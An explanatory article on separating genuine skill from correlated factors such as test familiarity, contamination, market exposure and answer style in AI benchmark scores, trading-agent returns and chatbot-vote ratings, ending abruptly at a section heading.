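# Separating Skill from Correlated Factors in Measured AI Performance

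## What it means to decompose a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test AI systems, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Developers publish scores with each new model, and readers tend to take a higher score as a sign of greater ability. Scores can also rise for other reasons. The developer may have used more computing power in training, or wrapped the model in better software. The training data may have contained the test questions, or thousands of questions like them. When people or other models grade the answers, a pleasing style can also raise the score. Decomposing a score, also called attribution, means dividing it, or a change in it, among such sources. Geneticists and investment analysts worked on the same problem long before language models existed, and several of the methods and many of the warnings come from them.

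Take a new model that scores 70 on a test where its predecessor scored 60. To say how much of the ten-point gain is skill, an analyst needs some account of how scores come about. The simplest account adds the sources up:

score = constant + (exposure × factor), summed over all factors, + residual

A factor is something that varies across models, tasks or days and changes many measurements together. The analyst may observe it directly, as with answer length, or infer it from patterns across many scores, as with general capability. The exposure is how much the score changes when the factor rises by one unit and the other factors stay fixed. The constant is the score of a model for which every factor equals zero. The residual is the rest of the score, which comes from luck, the quirks of a single model, and any factor the analyst did not think of.

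Suppose that for this test the equation is

score = 50 + 4 × skill + 8 × familiarity

where familiarity means how used the model is to the test's format, say questions with four lettered options. The old model has skill 1.5 and familiarity 0.5, the new one 2 and 1.5, and both residuals are zero.

| Source | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Skill | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 |
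| Familiarity | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 | 8 |
| Score | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The new model is more skilled, but skill accounts for 2 points of its 10-point lead and familiarity for 8. On a test in a format equally unfamiliar to both models, the lead would shrink to 2 points. The exposures of 4 and 8 do not by themselves make familiarity twice as important as skill, because the size of a unit of either factor is arbitrary. Only the products can be compared, because they are both in points.

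Equations fitted to real data have the same form. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted one to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their score is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and their factors are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), the period of release and the developer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they first convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with a rise of 0.79 in log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69% accuracy. Together, the three factors account for a little over half of the variation among models. Mertens and colleagues interpret the residual as the efficiency of the individual model, but it also includes the effects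 of anything they had no data on.

The word "exposure" comes from finance. In 1963 the economist William Sharpe proposed describing a stock's return, above what a riskless deposit pays, as the sum of a constant called alpha, the market's return above the same deposit multiplied by a number called beta, and noise. If the market beats the deposit by 5 points, a fund with a beta of 1.2 should beat the deposit by 6, even if its manager has no talent. If the fund beats the deposit by 7, one point is left over, and the average of these leftovers over many periods is the fund's alpha. Before this adjustment, the finance professor Roger Ibbotson told Cao (2020) in an interview, "people considered you an investment genius if the market was up." *Asset Allocation* (Sharpe, 1992) replaced the single market with several asset classes, so that each fund had a list of exposures. Alpha keeps its financial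 meaning when the trader is an AI agent, but "residual" is the better word for a benchmark score because there is no market return to subtract.

### When a factor is missing from the equation

In the example the analyst knew both factors. Usually familiarity goes unmeasured, and it does not vary independently of skill: a developer with the money to train a more capable model also has the staff to prepare training data that resembles popular tests. Suppose that, across many models, familiarity rises by 0.5 for each unit of skill. An analyst who regresses scores on skill alone will then find an exposure of

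4 + 8 × 0.5 = 8

which is double the true figure. The 4 is skill's own effect, and the other 4 belongs to the familiarity that tends to come with it. Collecting more models of the same kind only makes the estimate settle more firmly on 8. For the pair above, this analyst would credit skill with 4 of the ten points and leave the other 6 unexplained.

Statisticians call the error omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) defines it, for linear models, as the difference between the coefficient in a "short" regression, which lacks the unobserved variables, and the coefficient in the "long" regression that would include them. The short coefficient equals the long one plus the missing factor's coefficient times the rate at which that factor rises with the included one. Bias arises only if both terms of that product are nonzero. If familiarity affected scores but were unrelated to skill,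 the estimate for skill would be right on average and the effect of familiarity would go into the residual. A toy simulation in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) shows this effect on the residual: with a relevant variable left out, the estimated spread of the errors was 1.22, while the true value was 1.0.

Adding variables to the regression helps only for some variables. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the measured outcome, so the two appear linked. The developer's budget is a confounder here because it buys both skill and familiarity. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, advises controlling for confounders and leaving out mediators and colliders. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. If compute raises scores by raising skill, an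 analyst who holds skill fixed while estimating the effect of compute will find little or no effect. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. If a leaderboard lists only models that are either skilled or well drilled, skill and drilling will be negatively correlated among the listed models even if they are unrelated in general. The analyst has to decide beforehand what influences what, because this cannot be determined from the regression alone.

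*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) identifies what looks like a large omitted factor in published model comparisons. The study compared 56 base models (models without later instruction training), split by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Better methods could explain this lead, but so could the instruction data and test-like questions that developers had begun to mix into early training around that date. The paper distinguishes this practice from leaking the test itself. Most training data are secret, so the researchers could not measure the practice and include it in their regression. Instead, they gave every model the same extra training on task-like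 data and ran the tests again. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Compute still predicted scores after the extra training, and on MMLU more closely than before, so the procedure had not simply removed all differences between models.

### Sources that work together

The number of points a source adds often depends on the other sources, although so far we have assumed it doesn't. Suppose that better training data alone would add 2 points to a model's score and a better algorithm alone would add 4, but the two together would add 12. The extra 6 points appear only when both are present, and the additive equation leaves them out unless the analyst adds a term for the combination.

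The split now depends on which source is counted first. Counting the data first credits them with 2 points and the algorithm with the remaining 10. Counting the algorithm first credits it with 4 points and the data with 8. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages a source's contribution over every possible order. The data receive (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points and the algorithm receives (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, for a total of 12. With two sources, this gives each source its solo contribution plus half of the 6 joint points.

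The case for this rule is that only it has all four properties that *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists: the shares add up to the total; a source that never changes anything gets zero; sources with identical contributions get identical shares; and when the score is a sum of two sub-scores, each source's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Without the last property, one could instead split the joint 6 points in proportion to the solo gains, which would give the sources shares of 4 and 8. Both splits use the same three measurements, and no further experiment on the model could settle the choice between them, because it is a convention for sharing a joint gain.

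The biologist Richard Lewontin made the underlying objection in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing volumes. For the 12-point gain, we can still say how the score would change if we made a specific change to the system. Removing the better data from the finished system lowers the score by 8 points, and removing the algorithm lowers it by 10. These losses add up to 18 points, more than the whole gain, yet both are correct. A developer deciding what to drop needs these two figures, and the Shapley figures of 5 and 7 would mislead him.

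*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example of the same problem. An output equals X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the three inputs are independent and average zero. When all three equal 1, each input gets a Shapley value of 1, yet a small change in X₂ or X₃ moves the output twice as much as the same change in X₁. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued more broadly in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing such problems adds complexity, including the need for causal reasoning, which many users of the method had hoped to avoid.

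### Level, gain and ranking

"How much of the score comes from skill?" can refer to the level of a model's score, the gain in score, or the differences between models. Skill contributes 8 of the new model's 70 points, about 11%, and 2 of the 10 points gained, or 20%. Suppose that a year later all models have a familiarity of 1.5. Familiarity still contributes 12 points to each score but explains none of the differences between models, and skill explains the whole ranking.

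Another weakness of shares of a level is that they depend on where the scale begins. If we count skill from a zero point one unit lower, the new model's skill becomes 3, its contribution 12 points and the constant 46, even though the model hasn't changed. The 2 points of gain stay at 2 wherever the zero point is set, which is one reason to prefer questions about gains.

Investment researchers argued for years because they had confused these questions. Gary Brinson and colleagues had found that a pension fund's policy, meaning its long-run mix of stocks, bonds and cash, explained over 90% of the variation in its returns over time. Many readers took this to mean that policy explained 90% of performance in every sense. Ibbotson and Kaplan (2000), in *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?*, analyzed ten years of monthly returns from 94 American mutual funds.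 Policy accounted for roughly 90% of a typical fund's variation over time, 40% of the differences in ten-year returns among funds, and on average about 100% of the level of return. These figures are compatible. For example, if all funds passively held the same mix, policy would explain all of each fund's variation over time but none of the differences among funds.

Even the 90% had less to do with each fund's own policy than it seemed. When Ibbotson and Kaplan replaced every fund's policy with a single index of American shares, the average share explained fell only from 81% to 75%. Most of it came from market movements that affected all the funds at once, a point that Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010) repeated ten years later. The 40% also depended on how far the funds strayed from their policies. It would have been 81% if they had strayed half as far, and 14% if they had strayed 1.5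 times as far.

The share explained by training compute also depends on the comparison in the regression that Mertens and colleagues ran. Compute explains 32% of the differences among the 809 models. This is a Shapley share, since bigger models also tend to come from particular developers and periods, and some of the explained variation could be credited to any of these factors. Compute explains more than the whole gain at the top of the table, from Llama 2 70B at 30.2% to GPT-4.5 at 84.6%. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which at the estimated exposure should have added 2.9. General progress in methods and the difference between developers added another 1.0, and the residual fell by 1.3. These figures are less precise than they look, because the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates and the sample leaves out reasoning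 models, which do much of their computing while they answer. Dropping the models with estimated compute did not change the finding that compute is the largest source of the gain at the top.

### Association and intervention

An exposure estimated from existing models describes a correlation across those models. The faulty 8 from the regression on skill alone is therefore still useful for prediction. An analyst who knows only that a model has one more unit of skill should expect it to score 8 points higher, because more skilled models usually have more familiarity too. But a developer who raises skill and nothing else will gain only 4 points, so decisions about what to build should use the 4.

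Lewontin was addressing this confusion when he wrote about heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that goes with genetic differences. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change of environment. Otherwise, he noted, inborn errors of metabolism could never be cured. A variance share depends on which genes and environments are common at the time, so it can change even when every gene works as it did before. Holding one source of variation fixed can even increase the total variation, if it is fixed at a value where the other source has a larger effect. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. More than thirty years later, Northcott took up the critique and likewise judged the analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of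 causes.

Human geneticists can rarely fill in such a table by experiment, but AI researchers often can, because they can copy a model, change one thing and test it again. This separates the effect of that change from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took models from before November 2023 and gave some of them extra training on task-like data. The models with extra training scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than those without it, slightly more than the lead that newer models had shown. Giving both groups further training closed the gap. Training on task-like data is therefore enough to produce a lead of that size. We can only infer that it produced the newer models' lead, but the inference is strong, since the older models also gained far more than the newer ones when both received the same further training.

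Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to models tuned for mathematical reasoning. To equalise familiarity, they used one question with a known answer, then had the model practise on the benchmark's own questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In published results, tuned variants of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math led the untuned original by an average of 27 points. After the practice, that lead nearly vanished, except that a variant trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. The conclusion that most of the lead came from familiarity assumes that the practice changed little else. Models trained on one half of a benchmark did about as well on the other half, which rules out crude memorising, but the untuned model may still have learned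 some mathematics during its practice.

Unlike familiarity, which is a property of the model, a spurious pattern is a property of the test. It is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but would stop doing so if conditions changed. If the correct option in a multiple-choice exam is usually the longest, a system that picks the longest option will score well until someone rewrites the options to equal length. Changing a test's format can also change how models compare. On ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no lead for newer models under the usual procedure, which counts the completion a model rates most probable as its answer. When they rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with four options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

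## Regression on known factors in the returns of trading agents

Decomposition is easiest when the factors have already been measured, as they have in the stock market. Anyone can look up the daily returns of the whole market, growth companies or last year's best-performing stocks, but nobody keeps a similar record of how familiar a model is with multiple-choice questions. A trading agent is a program that prompts a language model with prices and sometimes news, gets back decisions about what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or simulator. Its score is the return on its portfolio, so Sharpe's split into alpha and exposures applies directly.

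### Two regressions

An analyst can work out a portfolio's exposures from the stocks it holds or from the way its value moves. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, use the holdings. Their benchmark, KTD-FIN, lets agents trade the stocks of the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. For each trading day they fit one equation across all the stocks:

rᵢ = f₀ + xᵢ₁λ₁ + … + xᵢ₉λ₉ + εᵢ

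Before the day begins, Zhu and colleagues use each stock i's past prices and trading volumes to compute nine style exposures, the x's. These include how much the stock rose over the past year, how widely its price swings and how close it is to its 52-week high. They rescale each style so that the average stock scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation, then regress the day's returns, rᵢ, on these exposures. The regression gives a common return f₀, which a stock with average exposures would have earned, a return λ per unit of each style, and a leftover εᵢ for each stock. They then weight the stocks by the agent's holdings to divide the agent's return for the day into a common part, a style part and a selection part.

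Suppose that on one day the common return is 0.5% and each unit of momentum exposure adds 0.2%. A fully invested portfolio with a momentum exposure of 1.5 and no other factor exposure should gain 0.5% + 1.5 × 0.2% = 0.8%. If it gains 0.7%, selection reduced its return by 0.1 percentage points.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, needs only the portfolio's daily returns. In his benchmark, rta-bench-1, agents trade 56 large American companies. For each run he subtracts the return on Treasury bills from the agent's return and regresses the result, day by day, on four factors:

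return above bills = α + β₁ market + β₂ size + β₃ growth + β₄ momentum + noise

The market factor is the return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus that of Treasury bills. The size and growth factors are the returns of small companies and the Nasdaq 100 index, each minus the return of SPY. For momentum, Wang ranks the 56 stocks by their return from six months to one month earlier and subtracts the return of the worst third from that of the best third. The regression coefficients, called betas, measure exposure to each factor, and the intercept, scaled up to a year, is alpha.

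Each beta is a single number for the whole period, which is a problem if the agent changes its exposure to the factors. In the crash of 2020, Wang's agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A regression with fixed betas can't capture such changes, so it may count some of the loss from bad timing as part of alpha. The Chinese benchmark avoids this by using each day's holdings. But its nine styles all come from prices and volumes, and none represents an industry. If an agent held mostly banks in a month when banks did well, the method could count much of the gain as selection.

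Neither regression can separate the effects of two factors that always move together. To limit this problem, Zhu and colleagues screened their styles with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other styles predict the one being screened. This inflation factor is 1 for a style unrelated to the rest and grows without limit as R² approaches 1. They chose the styles using data from before the test, so the agents' results could not influence the choice.

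### What the exposures account for

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models from ten developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The agents saw prices and volumes but no news, company names or dates. They could not bet on falling prices, and they paid fees on each trade. The attribution, in percent and averaged over repeated runs, was as follows.

| Agent | Total | Selection | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
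| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 53.3 | −4.7 | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.6 | −7.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 33.3 | −13.7 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 23.6 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6 | −43.0 | 23.1 | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.1 | −61.9 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
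| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

Qwen3.6-Plus earned 70.3%. The general rise of the stocks contributed 41.8 points, and the agent's exposure to style factors contributed another 29.2. Its selection alpha, the part of the return due to choosing stocks beyond those exposures, subtracted 0.7. Nine of the ten agents had negative selection alpha. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, was 0.2 points above zero, but Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures, so its alpha may not differ from those of the next two agents.

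Selection explains most of the differences between the agents' returns, although exposures explain their overall level. On average, the common and style parts added 58 points and selection subtracted 26. But the common part varies by only 13 points between agents and the style part by about 17, while selection varies by 78. Kimi-K2.6 had much the same exposures as the top agents but lost money.

Some of that loss may be trading cost. The four agents with the worst selection also traded the most. Their yearly turnover, counting both purchases and sales, was 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. At the benchmark's fees, yearly turnover of 100 times the portfolio's value costs about 10% of the portfolio. If the attributed returns are net of fees, the selection part includes that cost.

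The totals in the attribution differ from those on the benchmark's leaderboard, where Qwen3.6-Plus has 85.3% and GPT-5.5 has 61.3%. The leaderboard gives the median over runs and the attribution gives the mean, so subtracting a selection figure from a leaderboard return would be meaningless. GPT-5.5 ranks second on the leaderboard but sixth by selection.

The exposures also show how the agents trade. Zhu and colleagues ran eighteen conventional machine-learning models through the same simulator as the language models. Both groups favoured stocks near their 52-week highs, but the language models also favoured stocks that had risen during recent trading days, with an average exposure of 1.06 standard deviations against −0.12 for the conventional models. The language models also preferred volatile stocks, which the conventional models avoided. If many agents share a preference, they could all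 lose money at once.

Wang found a similar dependence on exposure in 91 runs of six models. In each run, one model traded once through one of three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 or the rising market of 2026. In 2022, all six models did better than SPY, which fell 18.6%, because they held less stock. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 1.4% that year, beating the index by 20 percentage points, but it made four trades and had a beta of 0.01, meaning it had hardly invested at all.

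In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculates this share from the absolute size of each contribution, so gains and losses do not cancel. For example, if exposures contributed +6 and −2 points and alpha contributed +2, the exposures' share would be 8 out of 10. The four factors also explained 66% of the day-to-day variation in the median run.

Instructions can change these exposures. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the six models, to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky, its share in stocks fell by 30.3 points on average and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. A stricter rule, to keep half in cash at all times, raised the return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 in 2020. No rule in this experiment improved the choice of stocks, but someone who saw only the 2022 returns might have thought the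 model with the cash rule was the better investor.

### How much one run can show

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run was unlikely to show one unless the agent's true alpha was very large. With about a year of daily returns, the median run's standard error was 7.2% a year, so an agent needed an estimated alpha of about 14% to pass the usual test. An agent with a true alpha of 7.2%, which would be excellent for a professional fund manager, would pass about one time in six. An agent with a true alpha of 3% would have to trade for about 23 years before the standard error fell to half its alpha.

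Pooling the runs gives a stronger test. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang calculated the interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, because runs of one model in one market are not independent. These models are therefore unlikely to have had an average alpha of even 1% or 2% in these markets. A particular model could still have skill, and the test covers only three market periods. The six models were also mostly small or mid-size, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Chinese benchmark tested larger models, so its lack of positive selection is better evidence of what strong models could do, although it has no error estimates like Wang's.

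Luck also makes it hard to rank the models by return. Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the average returns of the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. When Wang repeated runs with the same seed on a slightly different version of the code, the returns still differed by 5.4 points. In 2020 Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% in its one run with hidden names, against 17.2% for SPY. Its alpha was 3.6% a year, less than half its standard error, and much of its gain came from leaning toward growth stocks.

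### Random stocks and missing headlines

Wang also tested the agents' individual decisions, because a run has only one return but often a hundred or more decisions. He replaced the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. If an agent has no skill, its actual decisions should on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The agents averaged the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, and chance alone would put four or five in each group. When Wang swapped the holdings of whole portfolios in the same way, the agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile.

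Random swaps also correct for a bias in the list of stocks. The 56 companies are today's largest, so they are ones that did well in the past. An equal-weighted portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, more than twice as much as SPY. Twenty trading days after a decision, the stocks that the agents had bought were 1.01 points ahead of SPY, but the stocks they had sold were also 0.94 points ahead, so a lead over SPY is not by itself evidence of skill. The random replacements come from the same list and so share its advantage.

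Wang regressed the agents' purchases on the contents of their prompts and found that all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy a stock with more positive news. But the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the stock's return relative to SPY over the next five days, so this exposure added almost nothing to the agents' returns.

To test whether the news helped, Wang ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, on two of the models. One version of each agent received no headlines, and another received a different company's headlines. Returns changed by −0.3 points on average without headlines (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7) and by −2.2 points with the wrong company's headlines (−5.3 to 1.1). Yet agents with the correct headlines had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. The intervals are wide enough that the correct headlines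 could have added a few points to returns, so the ablations rule out only a large benefit. The five-day results of single decisions, which Wang could measure more precisely, were slightly better on average without the correct headlines.

### Leaked news and remembered prices

Alpha includes every advantage that the factors leave out, even those that exist only in a simulation, such as early access to news. Many backtests, which are simulations on past data, match headlines to prices by date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close can act on a headline from 4:05. Wang tested this with a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on the 2026 data. When he released each headline at its time of publication and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07% per trade. In a factor regression, the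 false gain would have appeared as alpha.

The other advantage is memory, since a model's training data may include what happened to a stock in 2022, just as it may include the answers to an exam. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was not distinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled much of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, while Llama 3.2 showed no measurable recall.

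Benchmarks can mask names and dates to make such memories harder to use. Zhu and colleagues replace each company's name with an alias and each date with a day number, including in the agent's search results. The prices still yield the same returns and volatilities. They can hide only the names, only the dates, or both, and compare the agent's behaviour. In one test, they gave Step-3.5-Flash a list of companies and no market data. It traded when it saw real names, losing 0.16% in the median run, but stayed in cash when it saw aliases. In another test, it had price data in both versions. It justified a purchase by calling the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" when it saw real names, but mentioned only returns, rankings and volatility when it saw aliases.

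This comparison shows that names influence decisions, but it overstates the role of remembered prices. Masking a name also hides what the company does, which a human analyst would properly take into account. Masking lowered the median returns of GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.0 to 1.3 points over windows of about 43 trading days. Claude Opus 4.7's turnover also more than tripled, so the change in its return reflects a different way of trading as well as the loss of remembered prices.

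Masking is not perfect either. Zhu and colleagues showed masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best models named the right stock only 3.0% of the time, but random guessing would do so just 0.3% of the time. No model got both the stock (within five guesses) and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time. One model placed the date within a week or so in 16% of cases, against 1.9% for random guesses, and a rough date could be enough for a model to recall whether the market was about to rise.

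In Wang's benchmark, masking mainly affected how much the agents invested. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs, each with one run that showed real names and dates and one that masked them. The runs with names returned 1.3 points more on average, but their market beta was also higher in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average, and significant alphas were no more common among them. GPT-5.6 Luna also didn't forecast prices better when it saw the names, even though it could recall the prices when asked. A model can evidently remember a period without using the memory to trade, so a recall test alone doesn't show that memory inflated its return.

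### Reports of positive alpha

Two studies from 2026 report large positive alphas. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL*, traded CSI300 stocks with their own money for 402 trading days, using software that language models wrote and revised under human direction. In the last 94 days the account had an alpha of 30.07% a year. The alpha's t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 1.69, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The standard error was therefore about 18% a year, which gives a 95% interval of about −5% to 65%. Adding factors for liquidity, momentum and volatility barely changed the estimate.

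The full record is much weaker. Liu and Chen divide the study into three phases, with alphas of −25.1%, 1.4% and 30.1%. Alpha over all 402 days was 2.8%, and the account returned 18.0% a year while the index returned 21.2%. The system also changed during the study. For example, the researchers switched it from daily to weekly trading after early losses. Even if the final alpha were real, it would be the joint result of the people, the software and the models. Liu and Chen call the result inconclusive and do not claim a lasting alpha.

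*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) has a better design and a stronger result. After the market closed on each trading day from April 2025, Chen and Pu asked a leading American model to search the web and rate each company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies. They calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated stocks at the next opening and holding them for a day. They collected the ratings before the outcomes existed, so the model could not benefit from leaked news or from memory of the outcomes. They regressed 158 daily returns on six standard factors: market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum.

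The draft's main result is a daily alpha, given as 0.184% (t = 2.46) in the text but 0.334% (t = 2.96) in the regression tables. Both are significant, but over a year they would amount to about 46% and 84%. The draft is marked as preliminary and its results as continuously updated, so the figures may come from different versions of the data.

Even the lower value of alpha may be too high, because the estimated market beta of 0.30 to 0.35 looks too low for a portfolio of 20 large companies weighted by size. A mismatch in timing could explain the low beta. Chen and Pu measure the portfolio's return from one opening to the next, while researchers usually measure these factors from one close to the next. If Chen and Pu used close-to-close factors, the two series cover different hours, so the regression understates beta and, in a rising market, includes some of the market's gain in alpha. Subtracting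 the index's return from the portfolio's gives a rough check. The portfolio gained about 50% over 158 days and the index about 26%, a difference of roughly 0.11 points a day. That is still an impressive lead, but it would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, using the standard error implied by the text's figures.

Trading costs would reduce the alpha further, since the reported alphas exclude them. On average, 57% of the 20 stocks changed each day. Chen and Pu argue that costs are minor because the gap between buying and selling prices was only about 0.02% for these stocks. Wang charges his agents at least 0.05% for each purchase or sale. At 0.05%, the changes would cost about 0.06% a day, a third of the lower alpha, and its t-statistic would fall to about 1.7.

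None of the six factors represents an industry, and the portfolio leaned heavily toward growth companies. If the favourite stocks were concentrated in an industry that did well in those months, some of that industry's gain would count as alpha. Wang's random swaps within a sector would be a good test of this. Chen and Pu found alpha only among the highest-rated stocks. The lowest-rated stocks did not do reliably worse than expected from their factor exposures, so the ratings did not predict performance in general.

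Chen and Pu's result is compatible with Wang's. Wang's agents chose among 56 companies once a week and saw at most three headlines for each, while the model that Chen and Pu used searched the web every night and rated a thousand companies. Wang also measured how much stocks moved after earnings news, starting from the next opening, when a trader could act on it. Across all 56 companies in 2026, the gain from that opening to the following close was 0.16% after costs, with a t-statistic of 0.9. He could not have detected a daily advantage as small as the one Chen and Pu report.

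## Adjusting scores for answer style and general capability

Some of the factors that may distort chatbot scores are easy to measure, even though chatbots have no equivalent of daily market returns. For example, a program can count the words in two answers, and a regression can estimate how strongly votes correlate with length. A similar regression can test whether a model has a high safety score mainly because it is capable. Deciding whether such a factor distorts the score or belongs in it is harder.

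### Votes between chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors ask a question, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts votes to ratings with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has one score, β, and only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB)

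The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap into a probability of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Leaderboards rescale the scores so that a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

In 2024 some of the rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini did surprisingly well, while Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. The research group that ran the site suspected that style was part of the reason, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it added style to the equation:

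P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·z)

Here z lists how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, list items and bold passages, and γ holds the exposure to each difference. Each difference is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. If A has 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and B has 300, the difference in length is one third, the same as for 60 and 30. The last step is to rescale each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across all votes.

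The coefficient for length in 2024 was 0.249. Suppose the standard deviation is one third, so that an answer twice as long as its rival is one unit longer. If the two models have equal scores and their answers are formatted alike, the longer answer wins with probability σ(0.249), or 56%. This advantage is worth 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, so a model that always wrote twice as much as its rival would win half the votes even if its adjusted rating were 43 points lower. Arena described length as the dominant style factor and formatting effects as second order.

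*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) estimated the same equation from new votes. Ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. People then voted between these chatbots and NVIDIA's own finished version, NVIDIA Instruct. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to improve it, after which people voted again. The coefficients are below, with 95% intervals in brackets.

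| Votes | Length | List items | Headers | Bold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| RSI Arena, stage 1 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| RSI Arena, stage 2 | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The intervals are wide because the two stages had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes the effects of these features hard to separate. The combined effect of all four features varied less between stages. If the models were otherwise equal, an answer one unit ahead on all four would win 66% of votes in the first stage and 67% in the second. With the 2024 coefficients it would win 58%. Voters in the new study may have cared more about style, although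 the units differ slightly because each dataset has its own standard deviations.

A simple count makes length look far more important than the regression does. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, while a coefficient of 0.169 implies that an answer one unit longer would win only 54%. The simple count also includes the effects of formatting and of the quality of the models that write longer answers. The regression gives each model its own β, so the length coefficient depends on whether a model does better when it writes more than usual relative to its opponent.

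Before adjustment, NVIDIA Instruct had the highest first-stage rating, at 1,182, and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra was second, at 1,161. After adjustment, their ratings were almost equal, at 1,094 and 1,095. The gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' chatbots shrank from 365 points to 208.

### How far a ranking can move

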